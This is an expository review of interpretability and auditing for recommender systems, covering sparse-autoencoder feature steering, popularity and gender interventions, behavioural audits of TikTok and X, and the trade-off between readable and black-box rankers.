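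For a broader test, Spišák and colleagues steered each user's recommendations towards the tag most over-represented in their hidden choices compared with their visible history. This imitates users who know what they want next. For each tag, they tried both the feature most representative of it and the feature most unique to it. For ELSA, mild steering with either feature brought in more films with the tag while keeping the list relevant, and the representative features worked better. For MultVAE, steering with representative features failed completely because many tags led to the same features. The unique features worked somewhat better, but not as well as in ELSA.

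Klenitskiy and colleagues set features to fixed values. For a user who had been getting mostly action films and thrillers, setting the science-fiction feature to 2 brought in several science-fiction films, and setting it to 5 filled the list with them. For another user, setting the feature to 0 removed only some of the science-fiction films, and removing them all took a value of −2. The encoder can never produce a negative activation, so that value puts the recommender in a state that no real user's history would. Across the five genres tested, values between −2 and 2 usually reduced NDCG@10 by less than 10%, while values beyond 5 in either direction could reduce it much more.

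Engineers who already know which property they want to control may not need an autoencoder. They can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the embedding that best separates, say, science fiction from everything else. Klenitskiy and colleagues trained probes on genre labels. The probes' correlation with the genres averaged 0.7, much higher than that of the autoencoder's features, but steering worked about equally well with either. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which is about language models, treats an autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. The advantage of such a set is that it can include properties nobody thought to look for, though the same paper notes that the list of features may be incomplete.

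Companies can also steer recommendations for their own purposes. Arviv and colleagues raised a genre-linked feature in Bob Dylan's embedding until he appeared in the top 30 for listeners who preferred metal, contemporary pop or electronic music and had shown no interest in him. A service could use this method to promote an artist without its listeners knowing.

### Popularity and gender

Recommenders tend to give popular items even more exposure, and a popularity feature would seem to offer a direct way to reduce it. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025) introduced a method called PopSteer, which they extended in *From Insight to Intervention* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2026). They do not ask a language model to name the features. In the later version, they create artificial users whose histories contain only items from the most popular 10% or only items from the least popular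 10%. For each feature j they compute

dⱼ = (average activation for popular histories − average for unpopular histories) / typical spread of the activations

PopSteer lowers features with a large positive d and raises those with a large negative d. The size of each change depends on d and on how much the feature normally varies.

The 2026 experiments included the right control, changes of the same size to randomly chosen features. On one film dataset, the system recommended 57% of the items in the catalogue at least five times each with PopSteer, compared with 48% with the random changes. On beer reviews the figures were 30% and 24%. On Yelp the gap was smaller, 36% against 34%, and when PopSteer changed only the features most strongly linked to popularity, the random changes did slightly better.

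The 2025 experiments suggest that the popularity signal was spread across many features. On film data, changing the 1,024 features most strongly linked to popularity raised the share of recommendations going to less popular items from 49% to 51%. Changing all 4,096 raised it to 62%, while NDCG@10 fell from 0.117 to 0.111. PopSteer is therefore a useful control, but one feature is not enough to read the recommender's preference for popular items. The single popularity feature that Arviv and colleagues found may likewise capture only part of the effect.

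*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* tests features linked to gender. It trains matrix factorisation on Amazon fashion data and applies a "Matryoshka" autoencoder with 50 features. This autoencoder has to reconstruct each embedding from its first five features alone, then from its first ten, and so on, which encourages the early features to be general and the later ones specific. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the features, and six were consistently associated with women's clothing and shoes.

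Multiplying the activations of these six features by 1.5 raised the share of women's products in the top 50 recommendations from 53% to 54%. Halving them lowered it to 52%. About 97% of each list stayed the same. The test covered 50 users and did not compare these features with six random ones, so it is hard to tell how much of such a small effect was specific to gender. The paper describes training the autoencoder on item embeddings but changing the activations of users, which may have weakened the effect. An auditor could not conclude from such a small change that gender had little influence on the recommendations, because other features might carry the same information.

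Autoencoders often split one concept across several features, so anyone who lowers one of those features leaves the others in place. In one of the tests by Kozaczuk and colleagues with known modes, the typical correlation between a feature and its best-matching mode was only about 0.35. It rose to about 0.70 when they merged features that pointed in similar directions.

Readable features also make it easier to search for people. Kozaczuk and colleagues used plain-language queries to search the embeddings of US shoppers for those who had recently become parents or moved house. Such people were 5.3 times as common in the top results as in the whole group. Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that a service could also use the named features to find and remove sensitive information, which is harder with an ordinary embedding.

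### How far to trust the labels

A language model can find a theme in almost any list, especially if the prompt encourages it to. In the fashion study, the prompt allowed Claude to answer "No clear concept" only if it could find no stable theme. It also required Claude to make a label more specific if it resembled an earlier one. The study presents the move from general to specific labels as evidence that the Matryoshka training worked, but if Claude labelled the features in order, this instruction could have produced some of that pattern.

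The study's numerical measure of coherence is also flawed, because it relies on the same embeddings that the autoencoder is meant to explain. It averages the cosine similarity between the embeddings of items that strongly activate a feature. A feature activates on items whose embeddings point in its direction, so those embeddings tend to be similar whether or not a person could see what the items have in common. Conversely, one feature with a consistent label for women's clothing had one of the lowest scores. Only a test with people or independent data could show whether a cluster of items means anything to people.

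Comparisons with simpler methods are more informative. On film data, Kozaczuk and colleagues searched for users with plain-language queries, using features from either an autoencoder or k-means. The top results were about equally good, although the autoencoder's features overlapped less and covered more of the relevant users. On shopping data, the autoencoder did better. Kozaczuk and colleagues also tested a finding from research on language models, that autoencoders with nearly random directions sometimes do as well as fully trained ones. In their artificial data, this happened only when the features greatly outnumbered the dimensions. They did not repeat the comparison on real data.

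Most of these experiments used small public data sets. The film data in the studies by Arviv and Kozaczuk, for example, cover 6,040 users and fewer than 4,000 films, with familiar genres. A platform with billions of posts has far more possible concepts and often no reliable labels to check them against.

### The part that the features leave out

Any embedding is the sum of its reconstruction and a remainder, e = ẽ + r. With dot-product scores, the remainder changes the score of an item with embedding v by r · v. If the service uses the original embedding, the features don't explain this part of the score. The remainder may be small on average but still matter for some users. A pattern that affects one user in a thousand contributes little to the average error, so training may not produce a feature for it.

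Explaining more of the variation usually takes more active features. Klenitskiy and colleagues chose a setting that explained 96% of the variation in the recommender's 64 numbers and reduced NDCG@10 only from 0.100 to 0.098. But it used 102 active features on average, so the sparse description was longer than the original list of 64 numbers. A stricter setting used nine features but explained 68% of the variation, and NDCG@10 fell to 0.087.

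Whether the result counts as a post-hoc explanation depends on where the autoencoder runs. If engineers use it only to study a recommender, Rudin's objection to second models applies, because the features can differ from what produced the recommendations. If the service runs it as part of producing recommendations, as Spišák and colleagues do, the features become part of the computation. With ELSA, each score is then exactly the sum of the features' contributions, apart from a constant for each item and an adjustment for items already in the history. Each feature contributes its activation multiplied by the dot product of its direction and the item's embedding. If "musical" has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the feature adds 0.6. MultVAE's scores do not divide up in this way because its decoder is a neural network.

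The label is still a post-hoc explanation. The recommender uses feature 2,491, and "Hannibal Lecter" is a person's or a program's summary of what activates it. Spišák and colleagues found that this feature was also the best match for the tags "FBI" and "Anthony Hopkins". Those matches are reasonable for the Hannibal Lecter films, but the "Anthony Hopkins" tag could mislead a user who turned the feature up hoping to see Hopkins in a costume drama.

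A service willing to retrain its recommender can avoid the remainder. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura, Spišák and colleagues (2026) compared their sparse version of ELSA with a sparse autoencoder added to an already trained ELSA. Each method could keep 128 active numbers per item. The table gives NDCG@100.

| Data | Original ELSA | Sparse from the start | Autoencoder added afterwards |
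|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.489 | 0.491 | 0.436 |
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.391 |
| Films (Netflix) | 0.395 | 0.393 | 0.341 |

Adding an autoencoder reduced accuracy by between 9% and 14%, but training for sparsity from the start avoided this loss. However, ELSA is a shallow linear model, and Vančura and colleagues leave to future work whether the same training would succeed with transformers, which underlie the sequential recommenders that Klenitskiy and colleagues studied.

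## The case for auditing behaviour rather than internals

The four positions above all try to explain a recommender's scores. The fifth starts from harm to users, which depends on what appears on their screens and how they respond. Nobody can determine either by inspecting the model, so on this view auditors should choose a possible harm and test whether it occurs.

A fully readable model can still do harm. Suppose a video service trains EASE on viewing histories that include those of people with eating disorders. The model may learn a large weight from dieting videos to videos about extreme fasting, because the same people watch both. An engineer could trace every recommendation to the videos behind it and find no error. Someone who can't read the service's code can still open an account, watch dieting videos and count how many of the recommended videos are about extreme fasting.

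Facebook once gave emoji reactions, including an angry face, five times the weight of a like. Anyone with access could read that number, but could not tell from it what effects it would have. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) reports that critics blamed the weighting for spreading misinformation and violent content, and that users saw less problematic material after Facebook reversed the change. The episode also gives some support to auditing internals, because a readable weight is easy to correct once somebody suspects it is causing harm.

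### From a risk to a measurement

Meßmer and Degeling argue that code alone cannot reveal risks that depend on how people use a platform. They propose a four-step procedure for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act.

1. **Plan.** The auditors choose a platform and learn which recommenders it has. TikTok's main "For You" feed, its "Following" page and its search suggestions each have their own. The team should include people from the groups at risk.
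2. **Define scenarios.** "Does TikTok damage mental health?" is too broad to test. A scenario names the affected party, their relevant characteristics, the harm, the platform's part in it and the wider effect on society. In the worked example, a young adult in a personal crisis sees too many videos about self-harm because of the "For You" recommender, which may worsen a general mental health crisis among young adults.
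3. **Measure.** The auditors list possible measurements and rank them by difficulty and by how much of the scenario each could detect.
4. **Evaluate.** They compare the results with the scenario, recommend changes and publish enough detail for others to repeat the test.

For the self-harm scenario, auditors could collect videos from TikTok's search results for 30 days and count those about self-harm. They could instead survey 1,000 regular users, or set up automated accounts that pose as 18- to 25-year-olds, scroll for an hour a day and pause on videos about depression. For the last option, they would have to decide in advance how many such videos would be "excessive".

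The count and the survey seem insufficient because neither would show whether the recommender sends these videos to people in crisis. Meßmer and Degeling suggest the two might be enough, but they also say that collecting videos in this way leaves out personalisation and that surveys give no causal information about the algorithm. The automated accounts would test the recommender's role, but not the effect on anyone's health.

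The choice of measurement also matters when auditors check whether a remedy worked. If TikTok banned certain hashtags, a count based on those hashtags would fall even if users had moved to new ones.

### Test accounts and donated histories

Automated test accounts, or "sock puppets", let researchers change one action and hold the rest constant. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) ran accounts in pairs. For example, one account liked posts while the other only scrolled past the same number of posts. The researchers compared the two feeds with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items. If each account sees 100 videos and 20 are the same, the index is 20/180, or about 11%. Even two accounts that behave identically get different videos, so a difference counts as an effect only if it is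 larger than the difference between such accounts.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, copied TikTok accounts. They recorded the messages TikTok's app sent to report what an account had watched, then sent the same messages from new accounts. In a test, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history. The researchers could then give several accounts the same viewing history and have each behave differently.

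They used this method to test how well users can get rid of a topic. Accounts first showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, and the topic soon filled between 38% and 44.5% of their feeds. In a first test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for copies of the accounts that kept watching it and 16% for copies that skipped it. For copies that marked cooking videos "Not Interested", the share fell to 4.75%, which was no longer distinguishable from that of accounts with no history. The button worked best even though these accounts watched each video before pressing it. But users have to find it first, in the "Share" menu or by holding a finger on the video.

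Kaplan and colleagues then ran the full experiment five times per topic. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. A "relapse" in the table means that such an account received significantly more of the topic than one that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | "Not Interested" beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
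| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

These relapses came after the accounts had resumed watching the unwanted videos, so they do not show that such videos come back on their own. A responsive recommender should react to renewed watching. Someone trying to give up betting might still want "Not Interested" to keep working after one evening's lapse, and in most runs it did. The accounts also had a single interest and never took up a new one, though a real person might.

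Donated data come from real people, who install a plug-in or request their records from the platform and pass them on. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of donated histories in which users left most videos unfinished, unlike many test accounts. Such data show what people saw, but researchers cannot rerun someone's history with one action changed. If a person watches more fitness videos and then receives more of them, the recommender may be causing the interest or following it. Donors are also rarely typical users. Meßmer and Degeling report that a German project on YouTube recommendations recruited through public channels and got a skewed sample.

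### Experiments on what people see

To measure effects on people, researchers have to change real users' feeds. They can do this without the platform's help by using a browser extension that intercepts posts and reorders them before they appear. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes this method in detail.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used such an extension on X with 1,256 people. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence. After a week of seeing 91% fewer of these posts, one group felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale, than a control group did. Another group saw more of them and felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates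 are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06.

The experiment isolates the effect of one kind of content, whichever model put it in the feed. It does not show that X's ranker favours that content. Piccardi and colleagues think the ranker probably does, because political posts attract more engagement than other posts. But the hostile posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones.

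*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. Together, the rankers narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a feeling thermometer. They had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. The extension that applied them worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

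Four of the five rankers aimed to reduce polarisation. The fifth inserted stories from credible news outlets to improve people's knowledge, yet it was one of only two that significantly reduced polarisation on their own. Discovering this effect took an experiment, even though the ranker's rule was easy to state.

Another design randomly assigns people to a platform's existing feeds. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned active US users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Those who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Moving in the other direction had little effect.

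Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to what users did while the algorithm was on. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and users followed conservative activists and kept following them after it was switched off. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. That result now looks less reassuring, because the algorithm could already have changed whom people followed. An auditor who inspected only the ranking model would miss this effect too, since part of it persists in the accounts users follow.

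### A standard test of guidance

Each of these studies used its own test, which makes platforms hard to compare. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard test, CtrlBench-Rec, which measures how well a recommender responds to guidance through clicks. Its three tasks are to find as many items as possible from a target category, shift the recommendations towards a chosen mix of interests, and obtain less popular items.

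Agents run by a language model carry out the tasks. In each round, an agent receives a list of recommendations and either clicks on an item or skips, and any click is added to its history. The method starts with 100 agents, groups those that behave alike and merges what each group has learned into a new agent, leaving 26. The table compares the share of target films that the agents found in 20 rounds with five recommenders to the share found by agents that acted at random.

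| Recommender | 26 guided agents | 26 random agents | 100 random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 27.4% | 23.4% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.9% | 10.1% | 20.1% |
| TwHIN-BERT | 12.1% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| SASRec | 9.0% | 6.6% | 15.5% |
| NARM | 3.7% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

BGE has by far the highest obedience score, but this mostly reflects the variety of films it shows to anyone, since random agents found almost as many target films with it as guided agents did. The gap between guided and random agents is a better measure of obedience. It is largest for TwHIN-BERT, at about 5 percentage points, compared with 4 for BGE. With every recommender, the 100 random agents also found more films than the 26 guided agents, but there were nearly four times as many of them.

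After 200 rounds, the guided agents had found only about 55% of the target items. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the recommender cannot reliably retrieve the rest, but better agents might have reached more of them, so the figure is a lower limit on how far the system can be guided. In the third task, guidance turned up only a few more rare items than random clicking did. All the tests used public film and shopping data, so they do not show how a live platform would score.

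### How long the findings last

Boeker and Urman ran their audit in the summer of 2021 and warned that its findings might hold only for a short time. In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to reproduce it and a later TikTok audit. The work took about nine person-months. Parts of Boeker and Urman's code were missing, the later audit's code was no longer available, and TikTok banned some of the accounts.

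Boeker and Urman's main result was that following a creator influenced the feed most, ahead of liking posts and watching them for longer. In 2025, watching posts for longer had the strongest effect. Feeds had also become more varied. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had an average similarity of 10%, compared with 35% in the original study, although other matching pairs in 2025 ranged from 2% to 28%.

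The algorithm may have changed between the two audits, but the videos and the test had also changed. Boeker and Urman's accounts sometimes watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of the other videos. Mosnar and colleagues corrected this, but the records they requested from TikTok were missing most of the likes and follows their accounts had made through the website, though they did include viewing. Following may have seemed to have a weak effect in 2025 because TikTok never registered it. Kaplan and colleagues used the mobile app instead of the website.

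The results also depended on how similarity was measured. By the Jaccard index, feeds from accounts in different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds from accounts in the same country. By a looser measure, which counts two videos as similar if they share any hashtag, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80–90% within the same country. One original finding was replicated, as about 36% of videos matched the accounts' interests, within the 30–50% range that the later of the two original audits had reported.

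For regulators, this makes a single audit weak evidence of how a platform behaves now. The self-harm scenario drew on a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that TikTok could lead accounts into long runs of depressing videos. In *ClipMind*, Gong, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) found no such spirals into extreme content for accounts interested in mental health or war. TikTok may have fixed the problem, or the two tests may have measured different things.

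### Finding the component responsible

Even a result that holds up rarely shows what caused it. When "Not Interested" cut the number of cooking videos, any stage from retrieval to re-ranking could have produced the same change in the feed. A user needs to know only that the button works, but an engineer who wants to keep the videos from coming back has to know which part to change.

Even an experiment run inside the company can leave the cause of a recommender's behaviour unknown. Twitter once withheld its algorithmic timeline from a randomly chosen group of users and found that the algorithm amplified mainstream right-wing posts more than left-wing ones. Meßmer and Degeling observe that the study established what Twitter amplified but not why. Later researchers suggested that right-wing posts drew more interactions, some of them from people mocking the posts. If so, the difference may not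 have come from a political bias in the ranker.

Because audit findings soon go out of date, Mosnar and colleagues propose repeating audits continuously, with software labelling the videos. Members of the same group took a step in this direction in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026). They used 68 test accounts and had a language model judge the topic and political stance of more than 80,000 videos. The model was at least 90% accurate in tests. Accounts set up with an interest in US politics drifted towards videos that were left-leaning or critical of the right, whereas several earlier audits had found a push to the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US may explain the difference.

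A continuous audit could help test such explanations. If feeds on cooking, fitness and politics all changed overnight, the likely cause would be a change to the system. If only the political feeds changed, gradually and during an election campaign, new videos would be a more likely cause. If TikTok announced that it had altered only its retrieval stage on a certain date, auditors could compare the feeds before and after and attribute a sudden change to that stage with some confidence. Without the announcement, they would know when the system had changed but not which part of it.

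## Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate than black boxes, and most comparisons on public data sets support this for recommenders. But engineers at large platforms report that accuracy keeps improving as models grow and take in more kinds of data. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists this improvement with scale as one of five main advantages of generative models, such as those built on language models. If readable models can't improve in the same way, readability may reduce accuracy only slightly in a small experiment but much more on a large service.

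### Simple methods against neural networks

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers proposing neural recommenders at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They reran those seven with the original code, data and settings, and compared them with carefully tuned simple methods, such as neighbour methods and random walks between users and items. These simple methods often beat six of the seven neural models. On data from the review site Epinions, one network placed the item withheld for testing in its top five for 42% of users, while recommending the most popular items to everyone did so for 54%.

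The original papers often compared new networks with other networks or with untuned older methods. In two cases, the code also used the test data to decide when to stop training.

The seventh model, MultVAE, beat the neighbour methods by 10% to 20%, but roughly tied with SLIM, an older linear model closely related to EASE. On the Netflix data, MultVAE scored 0.376 on NDCG@100 and SLIM scored 0.375. SLIM was slightly ahead on NDCG@20, while MultVAE led on Recall@100, by 0.548 to 0.529. For films, SLIM also beat neural collaborative filtering, which researchers often use as the black box in tests of explanations, by 0.447 to 0.437 on NDCG@10.

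A larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural models. Some simple methods, such as matrix factorisation, are not readable, but neighbour methods, SLIM and EASE are.

Steck compared EASE with MultVAE on the first three data sets in the table below. Mallea, Nebot and Mugica (2026), in *Alternatives to Shallow Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*, compared them on the other three.

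| Data | Measure | EASE | MultVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens 20M) | NDCG@100 | 0.420 | 0.426 |
| Films (Netflix) | NDCG@100 | 0.393 | 0.386 |
| Songs | NDCG@100 | 0.389 | 0.316 |
| Check-ins (Gowalla) | NDCG@10 | 0.132 | 0.113 |
| Businesses (Yelp) | NDCG@10 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Films (MovieLens 1M) | NDCG@10 | 0.319 | 0.284 |

The standard errors in Steck's comparison were only 0.001 to 0.002. EASE's largest lead was on songs, where popularity predicts people's choices poorly. Ranking songs by popularity gave an NDCG@100 of 0.058, compared with 0.191 for the MovieLens films. EASE also recommended obscure songs more often than MultVAE did. Steck suspects MultVAE's small hidden layer limits how well it adapts to individual tastes.

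Other models beat EASE on some datasets. MultVAE placed more of the hidden choices in its top 100 on Yelp, and LightGCN, a network that works on user-item links, slightly beat EASE on Gowalla. Mallea and colleagues raised the MovieLens 1M score from 0.319 to 0.337 by learning weights between pairs of users instead of pairs of items. An engineer can still trace how their model scores items, but showing the trace to a user would expose other people's histories.

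LIA's results are weaker evidence. Pan and colleagues reported that LIA had an NDCG@20 of 0.3578 against MultVAE's 0.3532 on the smaller of two film data sets, 0.3263 against 0.3227 on the larger, and 0.0982 against 0.0953 on Yelp. These leads are only 1% to 3%, and Pan and colleagues gave no error bars. The only other methods they compared were matrix factorisation and a basic autoencoder. They did not test SLIM, EASE or neighbour methods, though they describe neighbour methods as less accurate than modern neural ones. In the comparison by Mallea and colleagues, EASE beat MultVAE by 12% on the larger film data set. That comparison used a different split of the data and a shorter list, so the two leads are not directly comparable, but LIA may well be less accurate than EASE.

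*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found readable text profiles competitive on TripAdvisor data, but its standard baselines did not include EASE either. In a comparison by Öncel and colleagues, text-only recommendations were less accurate than EASE on all three data sets.

### What larger industrial models gain

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta (2024) gave an early demonstration of scaling in recommendation. They observed that most deep recommenders in industry improved little with more computation. Their replacement, HSTU, processes a user's actions as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. They scaled it up to 1.5 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) and reported a 12.4% gain on the main measures in live tests.

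Kuaishou's OneRec goes further by replacing the separate retrieval and ranking stages with one model. It represents each video by three codes, from coarse to fine, and recommends a video by predicting its codes one after another. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) compares four model sizes, from 15 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The larger models predicted the next video better. More training data also helped, though most of the improvement came in the first 10 billion examples.

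Newer reports describe further gains. *UniFormer* (2026) presents a scaled-up ranking model for Kuaishou, and *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) adds separate outputs for goals such as sharing. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) presents a more efficient successor to HSTU. *UniRec* (2026) and *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) test generative models against older systems on the shopping sites Shopee and 1688. The table gives results from randomised tests on live users.

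| Report | Platform | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Kuaishou; Kuaishou Lite | Multi-stage system | Time in app +0.54%; +1.24% |
| *UniFormer* | Kuaishou; Kuaishou Lite | Production model | Time in app +0.10%; +0.26% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | Kwai Brazil | Earlier OneRec | Time in app +0.37% |
| *Bending the Scaling Law Curve* | Meta video service | HSTU | Consumption, such as watch time, +4.11% |
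| *UniRec* | Shopee | Multi-stage system | Sales value +5.60% |
| *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* | 1688 | Non-generative recommender | Sales value +25.3% |

Even the small percentages matter to these companies. Kuaishou considers a 0.1% change in time spent in the app statistically significant. The estimate of the much larger gain on 1688 is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 21.6% to 29.0%.

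None of these tests had a control group that used a fully readable ranker. They show that new black-box models beat older industrial systems, but they don't show how far behind a well-tuned readable model would be.

Some of the gains also came from other parts of the system. Without a separate model to choose among OneRec's candidates, users spent only as much time in the app as they did with the old system, and likes fell by 2% or more. The old system also served stored recommendations at busy times, and OneRec replaced some of these with fresh ones. Against a control group that always received fresh recommendations, OneRec's gains fell to 0.20% on Kuaishou and 0.55% on Kuaishou Lite, less than half of the original figures.

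### Different inputs and different scales

The public comparisons mostly use a table of users and items like the one in the five-user example. OneRec also receives the user's age and gender, the time and length of each viewing, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. It produces a video's codes from the caption, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames. In one test, Kuaishou's engineers compared a OneRec model that received the full inputs with one that received only the identities of 256 videos the user had responded well to. The full inputs raised the predicted chance of a like by 13% and an overall preference score by 29%. Both figures are estimates from other Kuaishou models, not records of what users did. Still, a comparison that leaves out these inputs can't show which model would use them better.

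The basic form of EASE could not use them. It would give a new video no weight, because nobody has watched it together with anything else. Kuaishou also has billions of videos, and a table of weights for one billion would have a billion billion entries.

However, simple methods can use richer data. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tested one network that combined people's collections of scientific articles with the articles' content. On one version of the data, its Recall@50 was 0.054, while a neighbour method that compared only the articles' content reached 0.214. The network did better in some tests with lists of more than 100 items, but few services would show lists that long.

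Scale could also reverse the result. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, found that a simple formula fitted the error of several industrial recommenders:

error = a × N^b × D^c

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and b and c are negative, so the error falls as N or D grows. Changes to a model altered a, b and c but not the form of the equation.

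Suppose that, with D training examples, a readable model has an error of D^−0.05 and a black box has an error of 2 × D^−0.10. With 100,000 examples, the readable model has the lower error, at 0.56 against 0.63. With a million, both have an error of about 0.50, and with a billion, the black box has the lower error, at 0.25 against 0.35. Researchers with small data sets would then correctly find that readability doesn't reduce accuracy, while engineers at a large platform would correctly find that it reduces accuracy a lot.

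These exponents are invented, and the public results show no sign of such a reversal. Steck's data sets had 10 million, 34 million and 57 million interactions, and EASE lost only on the smallest. But Kuaishou trains OneRec on about 18 billion examples a day, more than 300 times the size of the Netflix data set, the largest of Steck's three.

Chen and colleagues also report a case in which a small test was misleading. Adding film genres to the input of a recommender built on a language model made it less accurate when they trained it on a small part of a public data set, but more accurate when they trained it on the full set.

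### Rankers that are readable in part

A service can keep its black-box predictions and use a readable formula to combine them, as Instagram's value model does. This should reduce accuracy only slightly, but it leaves the predictions themselves unexplained. OneRec uses a single learned preference score in place of the formula, so even the combining step is no longer a readable sum.

Kuaishou's engineers added one readable rule to OneRec's training. They set a maximum share for videos from content farms and reduced the training reward for those videos whenever their share exceeded it. The videos' exposure fell by 9.6%, while watch time stayed stable. The rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't explain how the trained model limits these videos.

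The one-way rules in Kuaishou's deep ranker improved accuracy. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model scores a video the user saved above one the user did not. For a basic network trained on Kuaishou data, the rules raised the AUC from 0.720 to 0.786. A version without the method's artificial training examples still reached 0.772. In a live test on a more developed model, users saved videos 3.9% more often.

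The constraint may have helped because a rule that is usually true gives the model information it would otherwise have to learn from data. Without the rules, changing the most important feature moved the basic network's score in the expected direction only 51% of the time, about as often as chance. With the rules, the figure was 84%, so they still failed in about one case in six.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

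To measure directly how much accuracy is lost by making a ranker readable, a platform could randomly assign users to four rankers. One readable and one opaque ranker would receive only past interactions, and a second such pair would receive everything the current ranker uses. Comparing the rankers within each pair would show the loss, and comparing the pairs would show how much the extra inputs help each kind of model. All four would need the same candidates, equally fresh results and the same amount of tuning.

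Someone would first have to design a readable ranker that could use all the inputs. It could compute each score by adding the values of separate curves, one for each input, and extra terms for a few pairs of inputs. Each score would be traceable, but with hundreds of inputs the trace would be long. Limiting the trace's length more strictly would make the ranker easier to understand but might make it less accurate, so the platform should test several limits.

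Engineers could estimate the effect of scale before the live test, using Chen and colleagues' method. They would train each ranker at five sizes, from a tenth to half of full scale, then fit a curve to the results and extend it. The five runs together would take about 55% as much computation as one full run, and the curves would show whether the gap widens.

Clicks alone would be a poor measure of the result. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes a live test in which people watched 9.3% more videos per session and disliked 8.3% fewer, while total viewing time and likes barely changed. A recommender can also harm people who post videos. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the next version of OneRec increased engagement but cut views of new videos by 45% on Kuaishou and 37% on Kuaishou Lite. If that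 discouraged people from posting, viewers might notice only months later.

The experiment should therefore run for several months and track how many users return, how satisfied they say they are and what happens to new creators. Even short tests can measure retention, since *Multi-Decoder OneRec* found a 0.19% rise in the number of users who came back on the seventh day. The platform should report satisfaction separately from time spent in the app, because a readable ranker that reduced that time by 0.5% would look like a serious failure by Kuaishou's standards even if users were just as satisfied.

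## Do users gain from explanations that are true to the model?

An explanation can persuade someone to watch a film or help them judge whether they would like it. These aims conflict when the film is a poor match, because a helpful explanation would put the person off. Neither aim requires the explanation to be true to the model. A false reason can persuade people, and an accurate description of a film can help them choose without mentioning the recommender. Fidelity to the model should matter more to people who want to predict or correct the recommender's behavior, but in user studies, researchers usually ask people how much they like an explanation.

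### Persuading people and helping them choose

In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl asked 78 users of the film site MovieLens how likely they would be to see a recommended film, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person judged 21 ways of explaining the recommendation. The most persuasive was a simple bar chart of how the user's neighbours had rated the film, with the ratings grouped into good, middling and bad. A statement of how often MovieLens had been right about the user's tastes was nearly as persuasive.

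The chart was broadly true to the model, since MovieLens made its predictions from neighbours' ratings. But the question measured only persuasion. Nobody watched the films, so the answers could not show whether the chart helped people choose films they liked.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, devised a test of whether explanations help people choose. They gave 34 people explanations for recommended books but hid the titles and authors. Each person rated how much they expected to like the book, then read about it in detail and rated it again. A higher first rating meant the explanation had oversold the book.

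One study compared three explanations for book recommendations: keywords that matched the user's interests, a chart of neighbours' ratings, and the user's own past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. The chart, which had been the most persuasive format, led people to overrate the books, even though it showed information the recommender really used. The other two gave people more accurate expectations.

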